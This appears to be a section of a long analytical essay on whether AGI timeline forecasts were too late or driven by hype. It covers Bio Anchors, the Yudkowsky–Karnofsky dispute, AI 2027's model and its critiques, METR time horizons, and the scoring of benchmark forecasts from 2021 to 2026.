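People often assert that memories of the AI winters held forecasts back. Muehlhauser's history quotes the AI researcher Patrick Winston, who told *Fortune* in 1982, "We're being whipsawed by our history", and worried that romantic expectations would again end in disappointment. His remark shows that past failures affected how researchers talked in the 1980s, but it is weak evidence about forecasts made thirty years later. Establishing the claim would require measuring how far forecasters discount new results because of old failures,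 which neither Muehlhauser nor Armstrong and Sotala did. An experimenter could measure this by giving some forecasters an account of the AI winters, showing everyone the same new result, and comparing how much each group revises its forecasts.

Surveys give some reason to doubt that the AI winters left experts with a lasting reluctance to give early dates. If they had, the median wait would probably have grown. AI Impacts puts it at fifty years in the 1972 survey, while surveys since 2005 commonly gave medians of twenty to forty years. The comparison is rough, because the 1972 survey apparently offered no answers between twenty and fifty years.

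### Warnings before 2020

If the later shift was a delayed correction, forecasters must have had evidence before 2020 that they failed to use. The evidence usually cited is the growth since 2012 in the computation used to train the largest models, and early results in which larger models trained on more data performed better.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, described many of the early signs in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He reported that the best error rate on a standard image-recognition test had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Errors in transcribing speech had fallen from about 24% to 8% on another standard test. Both improvements came mainly from deep learning, which researchers were also applying to games, translation and image description. He thought that deep learning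 plus perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality might be enough for transformative AI.

Karnofsky also suspected that researchers who answered surveys off the cuff were extrapolating from past progress and ignoring how quickly their field was growing. One prominent researcher had said that industry had probably invested more in AI over the previous five years than governments had since the 1950s. Ignoring that growth would make survey dates too late even if the AI winters had no effect on them. But Karnofsky also saw a possible bias toward early dates, since people interested in these questions may be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

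Some people did give earlier dates. In 2017, staff at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a probability curve for AGI without seeing the others'. The person who ran the exercise later reported eight median dates, ranging from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. The same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, reported that its research staff had moderately raised their probability of AGI before 2035. After Bio Anchors came out, Kokotajlo changed the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he found more plausible and, as he remembers it, got a median of about 2030.

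These examples show that people could reach earlier dates from what they knew at the time, but not that the evidence required earlier dates, since well-informed colleagues in Oxford disagreed by 55 years. People could also easily remember only the early forecasts that now look good. One participant in the Oxford discussions recalled that a couple of leading researchers were arguing for five-year timelines in 2017 because they expected scaling to work. They were right about scaling, but AGI did not arrive by 2022.

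Levermore (2023) checked the shorter-term forecasts that AI researchers made in 2016. AI had progressed faster than they predicted in text generation and coding, but slower in game playing and robotics. These results fit a surprise about language models better than a general habit of underestimating AI progress, which should have made the forecasts too pessimistic about most kinds of AI.

### Yudkowsky's argument with Open Philanthropy

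Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk at MIRI, has made the strongest accusations of bad reasoning behind late AGI forecasts. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he attacked Bio Anchors through an imaginary dialogue that begins in 1988 with Moravec's prediction of AGI by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that people can predict that AGI will come eventually, since human brains show that the problem is soluble, but that they almost never time a new invention correctly until it is about two years away, and often not even then.

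Yudkowsky thought comparisons with biology did nothing to solve this. Cotra's proposal called for about ten trillion times as much computation as a single human brain, which earlier forecasters had used as the basis for their estimates. If biology can supply starting points so far apart, the forecast depends mostly on which one the forecaster chooses. He concluded that Cotra should have thrown out the calculation and started again, and that publishing it with warnings about its uncertainty would only give it more authority.

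Yudkowsky thought Cotra's dates were too late, because he expected researchers to find new methods that would reach AGI with less computation. He separately criticized her method, arguing that the biological calculation "would tell us very little about AGI arrival times at all" and that correcting its inputs would not make it informative.

Three weeks later, Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the criticism addressed assumptions the report explicitly did not make. For instance, he said Yudkowsky had given the impression that the report assumed developers would build transformative AI with modern machine-learning methods. Karnofsky also thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood how the estimates of computation related to the foundation's overall timelines. Karnofsky saw the estimates as a way to set bounds on the date, an argument he developed in *“Biological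 anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

That defence supports the method more than the date. If the calculation gives a rough upper limit, an overall median should be earlier to allow for ways of building AGI that need less compute, unless something else makes it later. Cotra's allowance for the possibility that scaling would fail does make it somewhat later, but a reader could fairly ask why a median near 2050 still seemed right.

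Later evidence favours Yudkowsky's view that the forecasts were too long, but it supports his reason less well, because the faster progress came within deep learning.

In December 2025 he widened the charge, saying that Open Philanthropy and the Oxford part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, had reached their long timelines invalidly. He said these beliefs had controlled funding and that their holders had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He invited people with inside knowledge to correct him, but said that tolerance of internal dissent would not change his mind. He wanted to know whether anyone who expected AGI sooner had controlled substantial money or publicity before ChatGPT.

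One answer is that the foundation's published forecasts had allowed for early arrival. In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and said this was partly why risks from advanced AI would be a major priority that year. Cotra's 2020 forecast put the chance at about 15% by 2036. Yudkowsky did not accept such statements as a defence. He compared them to a well-dressed expert's announcement, aboard a sinking ship, that there is a 10% chance it will sink as early as next week, while someone else shouts for everyone to get to the lifeboats.

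People who knew the foundation gave other answers. One said that most of its spending on AI safety seemed aimed at cases with timelines shorter than 30 years or a higher risk of catastrophe. A developer of Davidson's model, which gave a date around 2040, said a working version had existed since at least December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. These are recollections, some from people defending their own work or their friends'. If accurate, they rebut the claim that the foundation acted as though it could ignore early AGI, but they don't show whether it had good grounds for a median near 2050.

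Kokotajlo's date of about 2030 came up in the same argument. Yudkowsky objected that a method that could yield either 2030 or 2050 must reflect its users' intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. His example shows that people could use Cotra's framework without arriving at a late date. It also supports Yudkowsky's complaint that users of the framework still needed a great deal of judgement to choose between the dates.

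The size of Cotra's error also depends on what one compares. A friend of hers suggested that forecasters with shorter timelines might have given AGI a 40% chance by 2036, against her 15%. The likelihood ratio will favour them by about 2.7 if AGI arrives by then, and favour her by about 1.4 if it does not. Neither result would justify how confidently people on each side now discuss the other's mistakes.

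Many outsiders expected even slower progress than Open Philanthropy did, which the foundation's culture cannot explain. Cotra had forecast billion-dollar training runs for 2025. According to a participant in the 2025 argument, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted that the largest run in 2030 would cost only $100 million. The foundation had published a far more bullish forecast than theirs, which counts against Yudkowsky's suspicion that it had somehow signalled to them what it wanted to hear.

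### Whether late dates were reasonable at the time

A forecaster could have given a late date without an irrational fear of repeating the 1960s. Nobody had a proven method for building AGI or had shown any skill at predicting when it would come. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it difficult to learn much even from past forecasting exercises on other subjects, partly because forecasters had often stated their predictions too vaguely to check. Wide uncertainty was the obvious response, and a wide distribution with a median in the 2050s can still give early dates a serious chance.

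The technical doubts were serious too. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data that people have not labelled, could turn out to be very difficult and dramatically slow the field. Language models learn from this kind of data by predicting the next word, and their success removed much of the doubt. Forecasters could not have known in 2016 that this would happen. To the extent that they chose late dates because of this problem, they were responding to new evidence when they later revised them.

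Forecasts that gave almost no chance of AGI in the next few decades are harder to defend. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and said such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky looked for systematic arguments for views like this and found none, and he saw no good justification for putting the probability of transformative AI within 20 years below 10%. Anyone who gave a lower probability in 2016 was claiming to know the limits of deep learning, which the people working on it did not know.

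Late dates are also harder to defend in forecasts made after 2016. The median forecast in the AI Impacts surveys barely moved between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-3 came out in between. Forecasters on the stricter Metaculus question had moved to much earlier dates before ChatGPT. The questions differ, and the Metaculus forecasters may have overreacted, but they were following AI closely and revising regularly, while most of the surveyed researchers were probably answering a question they seldom thought about. If anyone updated late, it was most likely those researchers, whose median dropped sharply only after ChatGPT.

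## The case that the change was a hype cycle

If researchers' forecasts shortened only after ChatGPT, the product may have drawn their attention to evidence they had neglected, or it may have impressed them more than the evidence justified. Sceptics of short timelines prefer the second explanation, but they often mix it with the claim that AI is much less capable than it looks, or with the claim that its capabilities are real but are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Neither claim is strictly about hype, which would mean that belief in early AGI spread faster than the evidence for it. People can exaggerate a real achievement, so an impressive AI result does not show that forecasters reacted sensibly to it.

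### Fluent text and real ability

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, a program that picked keywords out of a typed sentence and returned them in stock phrases. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. The habit of reading understanding into fluent output is now called the ELIZA effect.

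In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing label for a mix of technologies, and that chatbots string together likely words whose meaning readers supply. Readers who don't notice they are doing this may conclude that the machine has a mind and that AGI must be close.

If the ELIZA effect drove the forecasts, predicted AGI dates should have moved earlier once, when people first talked to a fluent chatbot, and moved most among those who had not used earlier language models. AI's later progress in coding should have had little effect. The researchers' revision after ChatGPT fits this pattern, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2026 revisions do not, because progress in coding prompted them.

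Bender had also made a technical argument with Alexander Koller in 2020, that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what it means. They illustrated this by giving GPT-2 simple sums written in words, which it got wrong. Later language models do such sums easily. Bender and Koller could still be right about meaning, but most AGI forecasts concern what a machine can do, so a lack of understanding would delay AGI only if it kept machines from doing some of the work.

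In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that larger models were not fixing deep learning's unreliability and that returns from scale might already be diminishing. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and models kept improving. Developers have since trained models on reasoning problems and let them run code, so the gains did not come from scale alone. This supports part of Marcus's argument, but a limit that engineers can get around in a couple of years does little to delay AGI.

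### What abilities reveal about dates

Doubts about benchmarks have held up better. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that the easier a task is to benchmark, the less it resembles professionals' complicated, context-dependent work. If so, forecasters who rely on benchmarks will overestimate how close AI is to doing that work, even if every score is accurate.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is the most developed version of this position. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without behaving like a separate, superintelligent species. In a newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a long chain of events separates a new capability from its effects. Developers must turn a model into a product, individuals must learn to use it, and organisations and laws must adapt. Better models don't remove the delays at the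 later stages. For instance, almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

The AI Futures Project replied that the most aggressive users, not cautious institutions, set the pace of adoption. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The surveys probably counted different things, but disagreement over how much doctors use AI today makes forecasts for 2035 hard to settle.

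How much slow adoption should delay a forecast depends on what is being forecast. Grace's surveys cover only feasibility, so slow adoption is no reason to give a later date there. It is a good reason to expect Cotra's transformative AI later, because that milestone requires an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project's dates depend mainly on adoption inside AI companies, where the argument from slow adoption is weakest because these companies are skilled at using AI and lightly regulated.

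Narayanan and Kapoor also expect limits on progress itself. They argue that much valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people and organisations, which society will not allow anyone to speed up very much, and that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because errors on real roads can have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project answered that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argued that self-driving cars took so long because they needed far more data than people do, and that this need could fall. This is a fair objection to a permanent limit, but forecasters cannot work out when more efficient learning will arrive just from the fact that it is possible.

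The two sides come closest to a testable disagreement over forecasting and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that humans did not evolve to win forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability includes the tools people use, and that people with simple tools can already extract most of what is useful from the available information.

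David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that self-improving AI need not lead to an intelligence explosion, because improvements get harder to find. He notes that keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also points to fields such as chess, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance.

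Lifland accepts something similar for one composite measure of AI ability, which he expects to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. But effective compute has been growing about twelvefold a year, so even logarithmic returns have produced steady gains. Thorstad's argument matters most for the period when spending can no longer grow so fast. It is an objection to forecasts that rely on AI researchers to compensate for that slowdown, but not to forecasts that expect AGI sooner.

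### Vivid events and repeated opinions

In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, participants heard a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, or the same arrangement with the sexes reversed. About four in five said the sex with the famous names was more numerous, although it was the smaller group.

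If availability drives AGI forecasts, they should move after a vivid event even if it contains little information, and the forecasts of people who seldom think about AI should move most. A dull but informative result, such as a better measurement of algorithmic progress, should hardly matter. Forecast dates should also drift later as the memory of the event fades. The researchers' 2023 revision fits the first prediction, but their forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier again in 2024 instead of later.

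Availability bias can favour sceptics too. After GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in the "normal technology" essay surged. AI as Normal Technology called the surge strange, because the essay had never claimed that capabilities would stop improving. It also questioned how reliable people's evidence was if one product update could change their view of where AI was heading.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein extended the idea from individuals to groups in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). When people hear an opinion often, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. Some repeat it because they sincerely take other people's apparent beliefs as information, and others only to win approval. One of the paper's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood built beside a chemical dump in New York State, where Kuran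 and Sunstein thought the public was far more alarmed than the evidence of harm justified.

In a cascade, forecasts should converge, and revisions should follow statements by respected people more closely than results. If forecasters are seeking approval, their published dates should move further than their private ones. Forecasts made in 2026 have not converged and still range from 2027 to 2050. However, a cascade could occur within a smaller group, and one forecaster's records give some evidence of social influence.

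In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland lists his past median dates for AGI with his reasons. He moved from 2060 to 2050 in July 2022 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks. By January 2024 his median was 2038. He has forgotten exactly why, but thinks it was probably because progress, such as GPT-4, was faster than he expected. He has also forgotten why he moved to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines.

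Lifland may have been right to listen to them, because they might have known something he did not. But if they had taken their dates from one another, counting each as separate evidence would have been a mistake. He had earlier discounted short timelines because he thought people who held them were more likely to go into AI safety work. His list shows that social influence played a part, though he attributes only a three-year revision to it. He no longer remembers exactly why he made that revision or the twelve-year one before it, so the influence could have been larger.

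### AI 2027's story and its model

Tversky and Kahneman also suggested in 1973 that people judge the chance of a unique event by how easily they can imagine a story leading to it. Ten years later they reported testing this on professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, although adding an event cannot make the outcome more probable.

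AI 2027 could have this effect on its readers, because it describes month by month how superintelligence might arrive. The critic titotal, a computational physicist, argued that its apparent rigour came from a model that could not support it. The model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolated METR's time horizon and put 45% of its weight on a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

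4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

Under the formula, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, even without assuming that AI speeds up research. The formula does not include the starting horizon, so an AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of human work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could do 15 minutes.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* answers that a much less capable AI would belong at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer. This is coherent, but the forecast date still depends heavily on how quickly the doublings shorten. The team had spent little time comparing possible curves before publishing the forecast. Lifland later checked the curve against his own experience of coding and thought it sped up too much at short horizons compared with long ones, though he did not consider this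 strong evidence. The team defends the general shape by arguing that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and that skills such as planning and noticing mistakes carry over from one long task to another. They now think they should have given such curves more than 45%.

Titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data about equially well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of only a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves can fit the same points. They also admitted a bug that made their model imply, when run backwards, that AI assistance had once slowed research down. Fixing it delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about nine months. With Lifland's inputs, the corrections together moved the median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of arrival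 by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

A correction of more than two years is very large when the model had placed AGI just over two years away. Readers who thought the charts showed that the model could time AGI precisely were wrong. The modelers never claimed such precision, and they argued that the alternative to an imperfect model is intuition alone. Titotal thought people should not base life decisions on a model this weak. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts many of his technical objections but finds him much more confident in that conclusion than in his views on timing. A 30% chance would still matter to someone choosing a career if she had reason to trust the estimate.

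AI 2027 cannot have caused most of the change in forecasts, because it came out in April 2025, after most of the change had happened. That July, Lifland, one of its authors, moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections made in response to criticism, which would be unexpected in a cascade. The AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers then exaggerated the group's retreat by comparing its old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported that they were somewhat more confident because their modelling and evidence had noticeably improved.

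### Gartner's hype cycle

The phrase "hype cycle" comes from Gartner, a consulting firm that has published charts under that name since 1995. In Gartner's account, a new technology sets off excitement that rises to a "peak of inflated expectations" and collapses into a "trough of disillusionment". Expectations then recover slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. Gartner put generative AI at the peak in 2023 and in the trough in 2025.

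In 2024 *The Economist* traced technologies through Gartner's hype cycle charts and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the "trough of disillusionment" never recover. A 2016 review by Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert found inconsistent empirical support for the hype cycle, partly because Gartner's analysts place each technology by judgement, on a scale of "expectations" that has no agreed unit.

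If AGI forecasts follow a hype cycle, the predicted dates should first become too early, then move later, and then settle. The move to later dates in 2025 looked like the start of a trough, but several forecasters shortened their timelines again in 2026. A believer in the cycle could call that a second peak, since the curve has no fixed length. Because the hype cycle is compatible with movement in either direction, it gives forecasters no reason to prefer one date to another.

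### Sceptical claims after the results of 2026

In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on what AI would still be unable to do in 2029. His tests included working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's instructions. Greenblatt found in 2026 that AI can often complete massive software tasks, so AI now seems much closer to passing the coding test than it did when Marcus proposed it. The claim that chatbots only imitate competence is no longer credible for programming.

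However, Greenblatt's finding applies to tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI would look strongest if *Lab vs. Life* is right. Naam's evidence of much shorter tasks in real work inside AI companies also supports that view. Sceptics therefore still have reason to doubt that results on such tests extend to nearly all cognitive work, although an AI that speeds up AI research might not need to be good at everything else first.

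The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts the quality of the evidence people accept. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, he criticised a warning of mass job losses that rested partly on someone's remark that AI agents could replace 80% of his call-centre staff. For 2026 he resolved to stop reacting to predictions and focus on what existing technology does. This is a sound way to treat anecdotes, but it would fail as a rule for forecasting AGI, because AGI does not exist yet and so has no effects to examine.

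Sceptics also have outcomes they hope for. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay stays popular mainly because people, including her, would like it to be true. Her suspicion, like the charge of hype, is about why people hold a belief. Judging whether the forecasts were too early or too late requires comparing them with what AI went on to do.

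## Whether AI progress exceeded earlier forecasts

A forecast of AGI can't be scored until AGI arrives, but forecasters have also predicted test scores, competition results and company revenues a few months or years ahead, and many of those predictions can now be checked. If AI progress was surprising, careful forecasters should have given the results a low probability, and most of their errors should be in the same direction.

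### Language models and mathematics after 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks for June 2022 and the three following Junes. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1%, and the best model reached 67.5%. Both results fell outside the range the forecasters had given a 90% probability. Their forecasts were closer on the other two benchmarks, which tested vision. Models did slightly better than predicted at recognising actions in videos (75.3% against 73.0%) and slightly worse at classifying images altered to fool them (66.6% against 70.4%).

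The miss on MATH depended on timing. Minerva, the model that raised the record from about 7% to 50%, came out on the day the question closed, and if it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. They also had little reason to try hard, since the prizes were about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express. These excuses don't apply to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record. Steinhardt paid the group about $2,500 for a separate forecast, and it gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would be above 50% even in 2026.

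Forecasters who took this surprise seriously did much better the next year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) checked predictions he had published in July 2022. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below his median, and the best MMLU score was somewhat above his median. Volunteers on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU score. Their median was 72.5% at a time when, by Steinhardt's estimate, combining two existing models would already have given 74.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to a commenter on *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. Steinhardt warned that two questions are a small sample, but his results suggest that a forecaster could make one large revision in 2022 and then be roughly right.

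The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place in the same months of 2022. Its superforecasters at first gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, although Minerva was about to reach 50% or had just done so. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but not by enough. In 2025 the organisers scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

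| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

It is fairer to treat the four outcomes in the table as one large surprise for the superforecasters than as four separate ones. All four depended on language models improving quickly, so someone who underestimated language models would probably get all four wrong. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities, which gives about 1 in 32,000, therefore greatly exaggerates their error. The experts were surprised too, though they had given each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters had.

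Superforecasters did no worse than experts across all 38 questions, which also covered climate, weapons and disease. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they didn't underestimate technical progress in general. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple formula that continued the current trend.

### Milestones in the surveys of researchers

In 2016 Grace's team asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 specific milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In 2023 Alexander checked their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He counted six milestones that AI reached earlier than expected and six that it had not reached by the predicted date. The median forecast for AI writing a passable high-school history essay was 2023, which was exactly right. By this measure, progress up to 2023 was no faster than researchers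 had predicted in 2016.

The researchers surveyed in summer 2022 predicted the same milestones much less accurately. By Alexander's grading, AI reached nine of them earlier than predicted and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% ranges. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and achieved five milestones that respondents had predicted were four to ten years away. Respondents also predicted that AI would win at top-level poker in 2027, although a program had already done so in 2019.

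Alexander suspected that respondents in both years had given a number of years that sounded reasonable for an easy, medium or hard problem. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later, about halfway between staying fixed and staying the same distance from the present. If he is right, the 2016 group's good score was partly luck, and the 2022 group's bad score came partly from failing to account for the six years that had passed. A researcher who made that mistake would be surprised by AI progress even if it had gone exactly as predicted in 2016.

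The 2016 group's median date for AI proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that by August AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples, verified by formal proof checkers, for more than a dozen open questions. If any of these results is hard enough for such a journal, the 2016 forecast was about 40 years too late, and the 2037 date that researchers gave in 2022 was more than a decade too late.

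### How METR's time horizon works

Benchmarks such as MATH become useless for forecasting once models answer nearly everything correctly. METR, the evaluation group, wanted a measure that would keep rising and would be meaningful outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which Greenblatt relied on for his 2025 forecasts. The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, so an AI with a two-hour horizon could finish a two-hour task in minutes or run overnight.

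METR timed people with relevant expertise on two collections of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and on 66 new shorter ones. The tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next steps. METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

log-odds of success = a − b × log(human time)

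The constants a and b differ between models. A 50% chance of success means log-odds of zero, so the 50% horizon is the human time at which b × log(human time) equals a. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of about 1.4. A model reaches that level only on shorter tasks, so its 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon.

By early 2025 the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR revised the test in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, and its estimates of the recent rate of progress rose. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

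Even with the longer tasks, METR had few left by February 2026 that the best models could not do. This made time horizons hard to estimate, because fitting the curve requires a model to fail at some tasks. Cotra, who now works at METR, explained the problem in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). The test had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, completed 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Human times for the longest tasks were also less reliable, because METR had more often guessed them than measured them.

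Writing longer tasks may not solve this. Cotra pointed out that people routinely divide a project of several months among themselves but cannot usefully split an hour of debugging. An AI that reliably does two-week tasks might finish much longer projects by splitting them up and keeping good records. The hours one person would need would then be a poor measure of how hard the project is for AI. She doubted that splitting projects up would work completely, because doing it well requires understanding the whole project.

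### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers for predictions about 2025. Half of the 421 people who took part expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they were much more bullish than most AI researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

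| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in Python software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
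| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasters in this group were close on three of the five benchmarks and clearly too low only on Cybench and OSWorld. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, and some people had the advantage of seeing that result before they answered. Even so, the survey shows that people who followed AI closely could anticipate most of a year of fast progress. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

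The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was less accurate. In late 2025 it forecast scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark that regularly adds new questions. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

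GPT-5.2's result looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, but a reader pointed out that it was based on very few problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 hard problems in the set. The four best earlier models had each solved only one, though together they had solved three different problems. The experts were too pessimistic, but three or four extra problems are weak evidence of how much they had underestimated AI.

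In April and May 2026 the same panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result exceeded the public's median and was within 24 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

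If a horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April doubles every seven months, it reaches about 3.4 hours at the end of December, which is exactly the median expert's forecast. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about 6.4 hours. This suggests that the typical expert went wrong by forecasting as if the slow trend since 2019 would continue, even if no expert did this calculation. By then, METR had already published evidence of a faster trend.

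Cotra made the same kind of error knowingly. In January 2026 the longest 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, and the old trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours to allow for faster recent progress, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. After Opus 4.6 came out in February, she called her software forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. Even at the old rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 35 hours by the end of the year. The confidence interval is wide, so there is some chance that her first forecast was reasonable, and METR may never be able to measure the December horizon well enough to determine the size of her error.

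Cotra listed ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of 2026, giving five of them an 80% chance each and the other five a 20% chance each. In August she scored them with help from two AI models. AI had clearly managed two of the likelier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem in that year's mathematical olympiad. It had probably managed a third, designing a simple video game. Of the less likely tasks, it seemed to have managed only publishable mathematical research, and several people doubted that it could write up its results well enough for a journal. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

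She had expected AI to manage about five of the ten tasks by December, and by mid-August it had managed three or four, so her list does not yet show that she was badly calibrated. AI was far ahead of her forecasts in mathematics and roughly on schedule in the practical tasks.

### Predictions that came too early

AI 2027 overestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025, according to its authors' own assessment in early 2026. For each measurable prediction about 2025, they compared how far AI had moved with how far the scenario said it would. A score of 1 meant progress had matched the prediction, and 0.5 meant it had been half as fast. Averaged over categories, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those 15 predictions concerned the computation available to AI companies, and the authors thought this gave computation too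 much weight.

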